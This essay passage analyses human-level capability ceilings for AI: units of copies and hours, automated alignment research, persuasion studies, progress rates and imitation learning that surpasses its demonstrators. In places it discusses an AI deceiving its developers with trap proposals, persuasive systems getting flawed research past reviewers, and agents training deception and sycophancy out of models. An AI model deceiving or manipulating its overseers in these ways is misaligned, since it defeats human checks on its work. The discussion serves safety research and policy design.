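A fixed number of copies working together is closer to a human team, but "together" needs a definition. Copies that send each other messages clearly count. It is less clear whether copies count if they never communicate but read and write the same files, or build on each other's published code, as strangers do on the software site GitHub. A narrow definition would let an operator split one project among many small groups that pass their results along. The number of copies also means little unless their speed is specified, because ten copies at a hundred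 times human speed do as much work as a hundred at ten times.

Counting human-equivalent hours of work accounts for the system's speed. Suppose the reference is ten median researchers working for a month, which is about 1,600 hours. One copy that thinks ten times as fast as a person and never sleeps would use up those hours in about a week, and a hundred such copies would do so in about an hour and a half. The operator would then have to stop or start on a different project. Hours are a crude measure, since a hundred copies working at once get in each other's way more than one copy working for longer, but an operator can log them and an inspector can check the log.

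The widest unit is everything that one operator runs. It covers groups that form without anyone planning them, and nobody has to decide which copies are working together. But it makes the ceiling depend on the size of the business. A translation company might run 100,000 copies, each on a different customer's document, and be no more dangerous than an agency with 100,000 human translators. The reference also becomes a whole organisation, for which the argument from experience is weaker. Several operators can rent the same model, so a developer's limit on each customer does not limit what the customers could do together.

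Some companies' safety thresholds already use a unit larger than one person. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, for example, refers to all of its research scientists and engineers. For a ceiling, it seems best to set two limits, one on what a single copy can do and one on the hours that connected copies may spend on the same project. Copies would count as connected if any of them can read what another has written. This rule would allow the translation company's work as long as its copies can't see each other's documents. A company that put all 30,000 of its agents on one research problem would reach the 1,600-hour limit in a little over three minutes at human speed.

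## Weighing usefulness against danger when setting the ceiling

A limit on hours controls how much work a group of copies can do together, but the developer still has to decide how capable each copy may be. The usefulness threshold is the lowest ceiling at which a system can do the job its developer wants done, and the danger threshold is the lowest ceiling at which it could do harm the developer can't accept. A human ceiling makes sense only if the usefulness threshold is lower. This is clearly true for a system that translates business letters, because an ordinary professional translator is good enough and isn't dangerous. But people who propose human ceilings often have alignment research in mind, and they disagree about which threshold is lower for that job.

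### How good an alignment researcher has to be

In July 2023 OpenAI announced in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it aimed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which it would run on vast amounts of compute to work out how to align superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team, which had 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The team had four years, and Leike gave the deadline as mid-2027 in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). OpenAI didn't specify which human it meant, and it planned for the automated researcher to help build systems more capable than itself, so human level was only the starting point. OpenAI also said that solving the problem included convincing other researchers that it was solved.

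The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team, and Leike joined Anthropic, where he has kept working on the idea. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, he, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built AI agents that outperformed human researchers on one open problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. OpenAI again has a similar goal, to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that would choose its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. Fortune (2026) quoted the company as saying it was "making strong progress" towards this. The new deadline is about eight months after the old one, and the new goal covers AI research in general instead of alignment alone.

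Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime alignment researcher, doubts that any living person is good enough for the job. In *I no longer believe that this civilization as it stands* (2023), he wrote that 30 to 50 years of hard work would not be enough without first making people more intelligent, because today's institutions can't tell real alignment work from bogus work. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website for their later book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare today's researchers to alchemists who sincerely believed that they were about to make gold. They want researchers who would know when an idea is going to work, and they think people one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann might manage this, given years or decades and a halt to AI development. On this view, the usefulness threshold is above all four candidates for the reference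 human.

*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* puts the danger threshold below the capability needed to solve alignment. It argues that an AI able to solve alignment would be smart enough to deceive its developers, who couldn't tell a correct solution from a trap. A developer who keeps rejecting proposals until one has no visible flaws may end up with a proposal too complicated to check.

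In *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, LessWrong user joshc (2025) disagrees on both points. He imagines 10,000 emulations of the most competent and trustworthy researchers, each running at ten times human speed, and expects them to do far more research in a few months than the field has done so far. He admits that some research has to happen in sequence. At ten times human speed, Yudkowsky's 30 to 50 years of consecutive work would take three to five years, and joshc suggests that the systems could gain time by arranging a pause in AI development. But extra years don't answer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody can tell whether the work is any good.

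joshc's other argument is that no system has to solve the whole problem at once. Developers would start with an AI that they can trust with research tasks of about a year. That AI would build a slightly more capable one that they can trust with two-year tasks, and so on. Vaniver, a commenter, replied that this kind of training depends on a sharp overseer, which is what the developers lack. Errors could also build up along the chain. If each handover had a 95 per cent chance of going well, ten in a row would have only about a 60 per cent chance.

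So the dispute is largely about whether anyone can check the work. In recent experiments, results differed greatly between work that can be checked with a score and work that only experts can judge.

### Research with a score and research without one

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested agents on problems with a score. The agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train ten bad habits out of small models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each habit had three to five benchmarks, each scored by the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the training closed. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which is low when a method does very badly on even one benchmark. For example, closing 80 per cent of the gap on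 two benchmarks and none on a third gives an ordinary average of 53 per cent but a geometric mean of zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores for general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising methods. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten habits. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150. But the humans couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods, so luck inflates the agents' best score. On three of the seven habits, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities.

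The choice of reference human also changes the result. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, while six human researchers closed 20 per cent on average. But the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal, whose author had no chance to revise it.

The agents seem to have succeeded without much originality. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods used one published technique. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea, and these did no better than 30 runs without one. The usefulness threshold for this kind of work therefore looks fairly low, perhaps at the level of a competent and very persistent research engineer.

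Anthropic also tried a small version of joshc's handover. It asked Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model than Opus 4.8, to fix an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The result is encouraging for joshc, but it came from an automated audit that people had designed in advance. Anthropic acknowledges that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and these may be the ones that matter most in a much more capable system.

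In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, and a separate budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' work as if they were reviewing for a leading conference. The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

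The agents did all the engineering, including repairing rented machines that kept crashing, although 9 of the 11 people Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors. But the agents' judgement was poor. They started with sensible ideas close to the original authors' own, tested them on small or hand-picked datasets, and gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their running budget unspent. When automated reviewers rejected their drafts, they added caveats instead of rethinking the research.

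Two papers are very little evidence, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. But a repeat of one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result, so the weakness isn't limited to one company's model. Each agent also had a helper copy review its drafts. The helpers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human experts, although an outside AI reviewing tool did recommend accepting early drafts. The helpers' reviews might mean that AI can already judge research better than it can do it, but Kirgis and colleagues can't tell, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good.

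These results suggest two usefulness thresholds for alignment research. A ceiling at the level of a competent expert seems high enough to fix failures that people already know how to measure, but open-ended questions need at least the judgement of a good researcher, which these agents lacked. Neither Yudkowsky and Soares nor joshc has tested whether the best living researcher would be good enough to align superintelligence, so that is still a matter of opinion.

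### What the best humans can do to other people

Even a ceiling at the level of the median worker allows some harm. An ordinary person can write a convincing scam message, and running many copies of the system would remove the main limit on scams, which is the number of people willing to write them. A ceiling at the credentialed expert adds ordinary break-ins, skilled fraud and forgery. A ceiling at the best individual adds whatever the most talented criminal or spy could do. In 1988 a graduate student who was far from the most skilled intruder in history disabled thousands of computers on the early internet with a self-copying program.

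A ceiling also limits only what a system can do, so its aims can still be bad. Hubinger and colleagues point out that nobody should trust a person who is trying their best to act like a hostile superintelligence, and the same goes for an AI with only human ability.

Researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions have measured how much persuasion each choice of reference human would allow (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each person rated a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or AI persuader, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. The human persuaders included ordinary people recruited online, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite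 debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had weeks of notice, paid research time and cash bonuses. Some later spent eight hours practising against the AI that had beaten them. The table gives the average change in agreement, compared with people who had chatted about something non-political.

| Persuader | Change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
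| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | about 13.9 |

None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies did better than the unlimited AI. The highest estimate for any human was 9.9 points. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised donations by an average of 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for talking to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

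People differ less in persuasiveness than in research ability. World-class debaters moved opinion less than twice as far as ordinary people did, while the best researchers can produce many times as much as the median one. Lowering the persuasion ceiling from the best human to the median would therefore reduce the effect of each conversation by less than half. The number of conversations matters much more. The median canvasser in the study had held about 10,000 conversations in their career, and 10,000 copies of an AI system, even running slowly, could hold as many in a quarter of an hour.

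When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the same message length and speed as the coached debaters, it lost its advantage and did about as well as they did. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. A persuasion ceiling that doesn't cover speed and length could therefore allow a system that beats every human in the study.

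These experiments may exaggerate the danger. The participants were paid volunteers who talked to strangers for longer than most people would read a political message. The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 points and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. Still, a short-lived effect is enough for a campaign that can talk to voters in the week before an election.

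### Separate ceilings for separate skills

The most dangerous skills aren't always the most useful ones, so a developer might set a high ceiling for mathematics and a low one for persuasion. This would work well if developers could adjust each skill without affecting the others. People who are good at one skill tend to be good at others. AI systems can be more uneven, as Kirgis and colleagues' agents were when they did professional engineering with a beginner's judgement. But nobody designed that unevenness, and a developer who wants a particular mixture of skills has to produce it on purpose.

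Persuasion looks like one of the harder skills to separate from usefulness. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, for humans and AI alike. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without limits and about 12 when slowed down. Slowing it down mainly lowered people's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned from it. A mathematician or engineer would also want broad knowledge and quick explanations from an assistant, so removing them would make it less useful.

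The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54 per cent, which implies an increase from about three to fewer than five. The slowed AI made about 12 claims and persuaded people no better. The debaters were presumably doing something else well, and a developer who limits only the number of claims would miss it.

Another approach is to limit how people use the model. In the experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI without training away any of its abilities, so the same model could write short, slow messages to the public and long proofs for mathematicians. But whoever runs the model can remove the limit, and a user could ask the version set up for mathematicians for a long political argument and then send it to voters.

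Training could in principle make the limit part of the model. Chen and colleagues' agents reduced deception and other unwanted behaviors while the models kept their scores on three tests of general ability. However, this changed what the models tend to do, and a model that has learned to refuse to write propaganda may still be able to write it. Anthropic notes that its tests covered only a few abilities, so the training may have damaged others it did not measure.

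Training a model in one area can also change how it behaves in others. Kirgis and colleagues mention emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on harmful answers in one narrow area behaves badly in many others. One of their agents found that training on only the style of such answers didn't have this effect, which suggests that the effect depends on what the training contains. joshc cites research in which models that had learned to follow instructions for answering English questions also followed programming instructions and instructions in other languages. If abilities spread as easily as habits, raising a model's level in mathematics might also raise its level in argument, but these findings are about habits and are only weak evidence about abilities.

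Separate ceilings make the most sense for work that a computer can check. A program can verify each step of a formal mathematical proof without anyone needing to be persuaded, so a system that is brilliant at proofs but clumsy in conversation would still be useful. Alignment research often lacks such a check. Chen and colleagues chose tasks with benchmarks partly because an automated researcher can be dangerous when people must judge its work and may miss its errors.

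Persuasion makes this danger worse. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. A persuasive system could therefore get a bad research proposal past its reviewers. A low persuasion ceiling would be most valuable in alignment research, but a useful system there also has to explain difficult ideas to the people who judge them.

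### How fast AI crosses the human range

A developer who aims for a given capability level will probably miss it by some amount, so the ceiling needs a margin below the danger threshold. The right margin depends on how quickly AI passes from average to exceptional human performance.

Yudkowsky has long argued that the range of human intelligence is narrow. On a scale that runs from a mouse through a chimpanzee to minds far beyond any person, he puts an ordinary person and Einstein at nearly the same point, because all human brains share the same basic design. If AI improves along this scale at a steady pace, it will pass through the human range very quickly. A developer aiming to match the median worker could then build a system that surpasses the most capable person who ever lived before noticing the mistake.

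Board games give evidence against this view. AI Impacts, a research group that collects historical data on AI progress, found that chess and Go programs took decades to get from the level of a weak human player to that of a champion. The program Mac Hack was playing amateurs in chess tournaments in 1967, but IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, until 1997. The two views are largely compatible, because people's brains may be very similar and still perform very differently, just as a bicycle with a slipping chain is nearly identical to a new one but much slower.

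Progress has been much faster on a recent test of reasoning. ARC-AGI-2, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of puzzles in which the test-taker works out the rule that changes one pattern of coloured squares into another. The average human test-taker scores 60 per cent. Leading AI models went from 3.0 per cent to 95 per cent in the 16 months between May 2025 and September 2026.

To turn this into a margin, we can use the log-odds of a score p,

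ln(p / (1 − p))

which rises more evenly than the score itself when progress follows an S-shaped curve. The log-odds went from −3.48 to 2.94, or about 0.40 a month. At that pace the models would have taken a little under ten months to reach the human average and about six more to reach 95 per cent. Suppose a developer wants to stop at 60 per cent and tests its model every three months. In three months the log-odds rise by 1.2, so a model that scores just under 60 per cent at one test could score 83 per cent by the next. To be safe, the developer would have to stop as soon as a test gives 31 per cent, which is about half of the ceiling it had in mind.

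This calculation describes a whole industry that was trying to raise the score as fast as possible. A developer who wants to stop can train more slowly and test more often. The scores also come from one kind of puzzle, and a score of 95 per cent doesn't show how the models compare with the most gifted test-takers. But if a skill improves at anything like this rate, testing once a year is far too infrequent, although it would have been enough for chess.

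Expert forecasts are a poor substitute for frequent tests. In the Forecasting Research Institute's late-2025 survey, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14 per cent on a benchmark of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was 5 problems out of 15 and that earlier models had together solved 3 of them, so the jump was smaller than it sounds. Even so, a developer who had relied on the median forecast would have expected that score to be about five years away.

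A lower ceiling leaves more room for error. A system that overshoots the median worker becomes something like a competent professional, whom institutions know how to handle, but one that overshoots the best human has no human precedent. If Yudkowsky is right that the range of human ability is narrow, even a ceiling at the median worker leaves little margin. The table compares the four candidates, along with separate ceilings and the augmented researchers whom Yudkowsky and Soares hope for.

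| Ceiling | What it is good enough for | Harm it lets through | Margin for error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median worker | Routine work, but not research | Scams and propaganda in large volumes | Widest, since a small overshoot gives a competent professional |
| Credentialed expert | Skilled work, and probably alignment failures that a benchmark can score | Skilled fraud, ordinary break-ins, persuasion at a canvasser's level | Moderate, but perhaps only months wide at the pace of ARC-AGI-2 |
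| Best individual | Open-ended research, and perhaps alignment if joshc is right | The best intruders, persuaders and weapons specialists | Almost none, since any overshoot passes every human |
| Team | Large projects that no one person can do | Whatever a skilled and organised group can do | Depends on limits on copies and hours as well as on ability |
| Separate ceilings by skill | Mathematics and other work that a computer can check | Skills that spread from one area to another, or that nobody listed | Different for each skill |
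| Beyond any living person | Alignment, if Yudkowsky and Soares are right | Harm with no human precedent | None that anyone could measure against people |

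## Training on chosen people: does imitation stay at their level?

A developer who has chosen a ceiling still needs a way to build a system that stays below it. Imitation learning seems suited to this, because a model that has only learned to copy electricians shouldn't be able to do more than electricians can. Specialists mostly agree. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, write that an imitator is not generally meant to outperform its expert, and that the exceptions add some further mechanism. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the limit set by the quality of the demonstrations a "ceiling". This limit has a short proof, but the proof depends on assumptions that rarely hold in practice.

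### Why a pure imitator is average

The proof comes from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*. Suppose there are k demonstrators. In a situation x, such as a patient's symptoms, demonstrator i takes action y with probability fᵢ(y|x). If each of them supplies an equal share of the training data, a model that learns the data perfectly takes action y with the average of their probabilities:

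f̄(y|x) = [f₁(y|x) + … + f_k(y|x)] / k

Now give each action a reward r(x, y), such as 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. A demonstrator's level R(fᵢ) is their average reward over all situations. To calculate it, we multiply each probability by a fixed reward and add up the results, so R is linear in the probabilities. Averaging the probabilities therefore averages the rewards:

R(f̄) = [R(f₁) + … + R(f_k)] / k ≤ the largest R(fᵢ)

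A model that perfectly imitates several people performs at their average, so it can't beat the best of them. If three doctors diagnose 50, 60 and 90 per cent of patients correctly, a model that imitates all three equally will get about 67 per cent right. For the model to reach 90 per cent, the developer would have to train it on the third doctor alone.

Long tasks don't change this as long as the model remembers what it has done so far. Suppose Ann always gets the first half of a repair right and the second half wrong, and Bob does the opposite, so neither ever finishes a repair. A model that looks only at the current step would copy each of them half the time at each step and finish a quarter of its repairs. A model that remembers getting the first half right would continue copying Ann and get the second half wrong, so it would never finish a repair either. Language models take earlier text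 into account, so the proof applies to them if we treat the whole repair as one action.

Real imitators also have limited data, and can perform below the demonstrators' average when they drift into situations that no demonstrator faced. But the proof assumes that people use the model's probabilities unchanged, and that every demonstrator is equally likely to have supplied any given example. If either assumption is false, the model can outperform everyone it learned from.

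### Turning imitation into a vote

After a model works out a probability for each possible action, a program picks one at random according to those probabilities. Most programs let the user change the probabilities first with a setting called temperature, written τ. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1:

new probability of y = p(y)^(1/τ) / (sum of p^(1/τ) over all actions)

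At temperature τ = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. Suppose a chess model gives move A a probability of 50 per cent, and moves B and C 25 per cent each. At τ = 0.5 the model plays A two thirds of the time, and at τ = 0.1 it plays A 99.8 per cent of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always picks the most likely action. Because its probabilities are an average over the demonstrators, this amounts to taking a vote among them and choosing the action with the most votes.

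A model trained on several people can do better than any of them, because sampling at a low temperature favours their most common answer. Suppose one apprentice wires a socket correctly 40 per cent of the time and otherwise makes mistake A, while another also gets it right 40 per cent of the time but otherwise makes mistake B. A model that learns equally from both gives the right wiring a probability of 40 per cent and each mistake 30 per cent. At τ = 1 it gets the socket right 40 per cent of the time, as the proof predicts, but at a low enough temperature it almost always gets it right.

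A developer who trains on a single reference human can still get a system that is better than that person. For example, if a typist hits the right key 95 per cent of the time and otherwise hits a random neighbour, a model trained on their typing and sampled at a low temperature would never mistype.

A low temperature doesn't always help. Zhang and colleagues prove that it makes a model better than its best demonstrator if and only if always choosing the most likely action would. If most demonstrators make the same mistake, a low temperature leads the model to make that mistake more often.

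### Chess models that beat their teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess, where ratings measure skill precisely. They used about a billion human games played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023 to train three models with 50 million parameters each. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300 and the third on players up to 1500. The training data included the moves as text and each game's result, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

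Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker settings. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players up to 1000 was nearer 1450, which is 450 points above the best player it had learned from. A player with a 450-point advantage should score about 93 per cent. At a temperature of 1, neither model passed the rating limit of its training players. The model trained on players up to 1500 didn't pass its limit at any temperature.

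The improvement on a typical move was small. Zhang and colleagues looked at 100 games by the model trained on players rated up to 1000, and used Stockfish to estimate its chance of winning after each move. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised this chance by an average of 2.15 percentage points, and by over 5 points in some positions. The model also chose Stockfish's top move 30 per cent of the time instead of 23 per cent. This fits how weak players lose, since they often play reasonably for many moves and then make one serious blunder, and different players blunder in different places.

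Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because better players make less varied mistakes. In positions that came up more than a hundred times, they found that choices varied most among players rated up to 1000, less among those up to 1300 and least among those up to 1500. On their account, a 1000-rated player plays roughly like a 1500-rated player with random errors added, but the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. The measurement covers mainly openings and endgames, since most positions in the middle of a game occur only once.

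Another possible explanation is the size of the network. The first two models stopped improving at about the same rating, and the third got no higher, so 1500 may be about as well as a network this size can play without seeing the board. Training a much larger network on the same games would help separate the two explanations. If size was the limit, a developer who relied on the variety of errors to predict a model's level would underestimate what a bigger model could do.

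Zhang and colleagues caution that their result shows only "denoising of errors" and gives no evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert couldn't. Every good move the models played was one that some weak player might have played. This still matters for setting a ceiling, because a system that finds no new solutions but avoids the reference human's occasional errors may be far more capable than that person.

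### Mistakes that people share

Consider eleven demonstrators who answer yes-or-no questions, each of them right 60 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least six are right is

Σ C(11, j) × 0.6^j × 0.4^(11−j), for j from 6 to 11, ≈ 0.75

where C(11, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from eleven. So a model that follows the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time, and with 101 such demonstrators it would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

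If all eleven learned from the same faulty textbook and always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 60 per cent of the time, just like each of them. If they instead all repeat the textbook on half the questions and answer independently on the rest, the majority is right about 68 per cent of the time. Voting can also lower accuracy. If each person is right only 40 per cent of the time because the question is misleading, the majority of eleven independent people is right only about 25 per cent of the time.

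Maia, a chess program built to play like ordinary people, gives some idea of how much real players' mistakes overlap. Its builders trained nine versions, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1999, on 12 million games each. Every version plays above the level of the players it learned from, according to Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*. They compare the 1100 version to a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

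But Maia also predicts the exact move more than 25 per cent of the time when a player makes a terrible blunder, such as giving away the queen. Random blunders would be impossible to predict, so players at the same level must share many of them. The version trained on 1100-rated players is also much better at predicting 1100-rated players than 1900-rated ones, which suggests a typical way to play at that level. Sampling at a low temperature would remove the individual slips and leave the shared habits, so the system would be somewhat above its demonstrators' level but keep many of their usual weaknesses.

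This gives imitation an advantage over handicapping a stronger system to bring it down to human level. The University of Toronto website for Maia describes tests of Stockfish with limits on how many moves it could look ahead. The handicapped versions matched human moves only about 35 to 40 per cent of the time, compared with over 50 per cent for Maia. Even a version that looked one move ahead predicted 1900-rated players better than 1100-rated ones, so its weak play didn't resemble a weak player's. The argument from experience assumes that employers and inspectors know which mistakes people make, but a handicapped system with the right average score may still make mistakes that nobody expects.

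### Learning from the right person

A model can also beat its demonstrators without any vote, if people mostly provide examples of what they are good at. Suppose a lawyer answers 90 per cent of legal questions correctly and 10 per cent of medical ones, and a doctor does the opposite. On an even mixture of questions, each is right half the time. If each writes 90 per cent of the examples in their own field and the other writes the rest, an imitator at τ = 1 would be right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent, of the time in both fields. The averaging proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that both write equally often about everything.

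*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this skill selection, and shows that it requires people to write more about the topics they are better at than other people. The paper tested it with simulated experts who each knew only 1 or 10 per cent of a large set of made-up facts. A model trained on enough experts who mostly wrote about what they knew was nearly perfectly accurate. The internet probably meets this condition to some degree, since lawyers write more about law than other people do. Selection also works where voting fails, because a model can follow the few people who know a subject even if everyone else shares the same misconception.

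A developer can go further and have the model work out who is good at what. In Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, the training data say which demonstrator did what, but not how good anyone is. The method assumes that there is a best policy π*, meaning the best way to act in each situation. A demonstrator with expertise ρ in a situation follows π* with probability ρ and otherwise acts at random:

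probability of action a = ρ × π*(a) + (1 − ρ) / (number of possible actions)

Training finds the policy and the expertise levels that together make the recorded behaviour most likely. The developer then keeps the estimate of π* and discards the random part of the demonstrators' behaviour.

In one experiment, Beliaev and colleagues used three simulated demonstrators and three small computer games, such as unlocking a door or crossing a strip of lava. Each demonstrator was an expert at one game and played the other two properly only a fraction β of the time. The table gives average scores over all three games, where 1 is the maximum.

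| β, proper play outside the speciality | Average demonstrator | Best demonstrator | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The learner easily beat its best demonstrator when each demonstrator was good at only one game. When all the demonstrators were good at every game, there were no separate skills to combine, and the learner did slightly worse than they did.

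Beliaev and colleagues also used recordings of six people operating a robot arm to put a square nut on a rod. Two of the operators were skilled, two middling and two poor. A standard imitator succeeded 66 per cent of the time when it learned only from the skilled pair, and 78 per cent of the time when it learned from all six. Using all six tripled the data, which apparently mattered more than the lower average skill. So a developer who adds weaker demonstrators to lower a model's level could end up raising it.

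Because the formula treats every departure from the best policy as random, a mistake that most demonstrators share looks like good practice, and the one person who avoids it looks incompetent. Newer research also aims to do better than the average demonstrator. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), for instance, aims to match the best policy by giving each demonstrator an expertise level and also scoring individual actions. Other methods go beyond pure imitation by letting the imitator explore. In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) rewarded the model for trying unfamiliar actions, and it outperformed the expert on video games and simulated robots.

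### Outside chess

Abreu and colleagues tested the voting effect on facts instead of chess moves. They invented facts about fictional people, countries and occupations, and trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on paragraphs by simulated experts. Each expert was right about only 20 per cent of the facts and wrong about the rest. When the model learned from 100 such experts and always gave its most likely answer, it got over 80 per cent of the facts right. At τ = 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' own.

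A vote can succeed even when four voters in five are wrong. For any one fact, about 20 of the 100 experts give the true answer, while the other 80 give wrong answers scattered over many possible names, so the true answer gets the most votes. With only four possible wrong answers, each would also get about 20 votes and the winner would be largely a matter of luck.

For a harder test, Abreu and colleagues switched to a larger language model, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. It could sometimes answer questions that none of its experts could. Suppose a botanist knows which island a plant grows on, and a historian knows which navy once held the island. Neither can tell you which navy held the plant's home, but a model that learned from both might. On such questions, the model was right 34 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a simple guessing rule. When it wrote down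 the intermediate step, it was right more than 60 per cent of the time. These results required 80,000 examples of two-step questions that single experts could answer. Combining known facts in an artificial world is some way from original research, but it goes beyond removing errors.

Experiments with real language models also provide evidence, though they are less informative about ceilings. Zhang and colleagues found that several models answered questions about Wikipedia articles better at lower temperatures. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) used a stronger version of the same idea. An ordinary low temperature favours the likeliest next word at each point, whereas this method favours whole answers to which the model assigns a high probability. If one answer is twice as probable as another, raising both probabilities to the fourth power makes it 16 times as probable. With no further training,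 the method brought models that had only learned to predict text up to the level of versions that had also had reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

Later tests showed limits to power sampling. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), it raised scores on a set of 500 mathematics problems by 2.35 to 3.50 percentage points. On a harder competition from 2025, it raised one model's score from 9.6 to 13.8 per cent, but always choosing the most likely next word gave 13.3 per cent. Across the tests, the versions trained with reinforcement learning scored about 5 to 14 points higher than power sampling. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that power sampling beats ordinary low-temperature sampling only when the model already suits the task.

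Nobody can say whether these models surpassed their demonstrators, because their training text comes from millions of writers who have no ratings. But the gains came from changing only how a program picks from the model's probabilities. A capability ceiling that holds at one sampling setting may therefore fail at another, and users can usually change the setting.

### If the demonstrators are the best people

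A developer who sets the ceiling at the best individual might hope that voting will add little, since excellent people make fewer and less varied mistakes. *UniMaia* (2026), which describes another model of human chess, gives this some support. The model's predictions were generally more accurate for higher-rated players, as we would expect if those players choose less randomly.

But the gain depends more on the kind of mistakes than on their number. Suppose each of eleven experts is right 90 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent slips, a majority vote is right 99.97 per cent of the time. If they all miss the same 10 per cent of questions because nobody in the field can answer them, voting doesn't help. A model trained to imitate the best researchers would probably make few slips but still miss the questions that none of them can answer.

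Removing slips can make a system much more dangerous without making it any cleverer. Suppose a computer break-in takes 50 steps, and the best human intruder has a 95 per cent chance of getting each one right. She will get all 50 right only about 8 per cent of the time. A model that learned from her but never slips would succeed nearly every time, so a ceiling at her level would have failed even though the model knows nothing she doesn't.

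Recruiting the best people from many fields causes a different problem. One model that learns from the best chemist, programmer and negotiator has all their skills at once, so, as with the lawyer and the doctor, it matches a composite person who doesn't exist. A developer can avoid this by training a separate model for each field, but would then have to run several systems.

The best people also produce very little data. Each version of Maia learned from 12 million games. *Matilda* (2026), which studies how to predict very strong players, found only 105 verified human accounts rated 3000 or above for its tests. If each of those players had 10,000 recorded games, a generous guess, they would have about a million in total, or a twelfth of the number used to train each Maia. Scientists write far fewer papers than chess players play games. The median physicist in the citation study described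 earlier wrote about 28 papers, and even a hundred stars with a hundred papers each would supply only 10,000.

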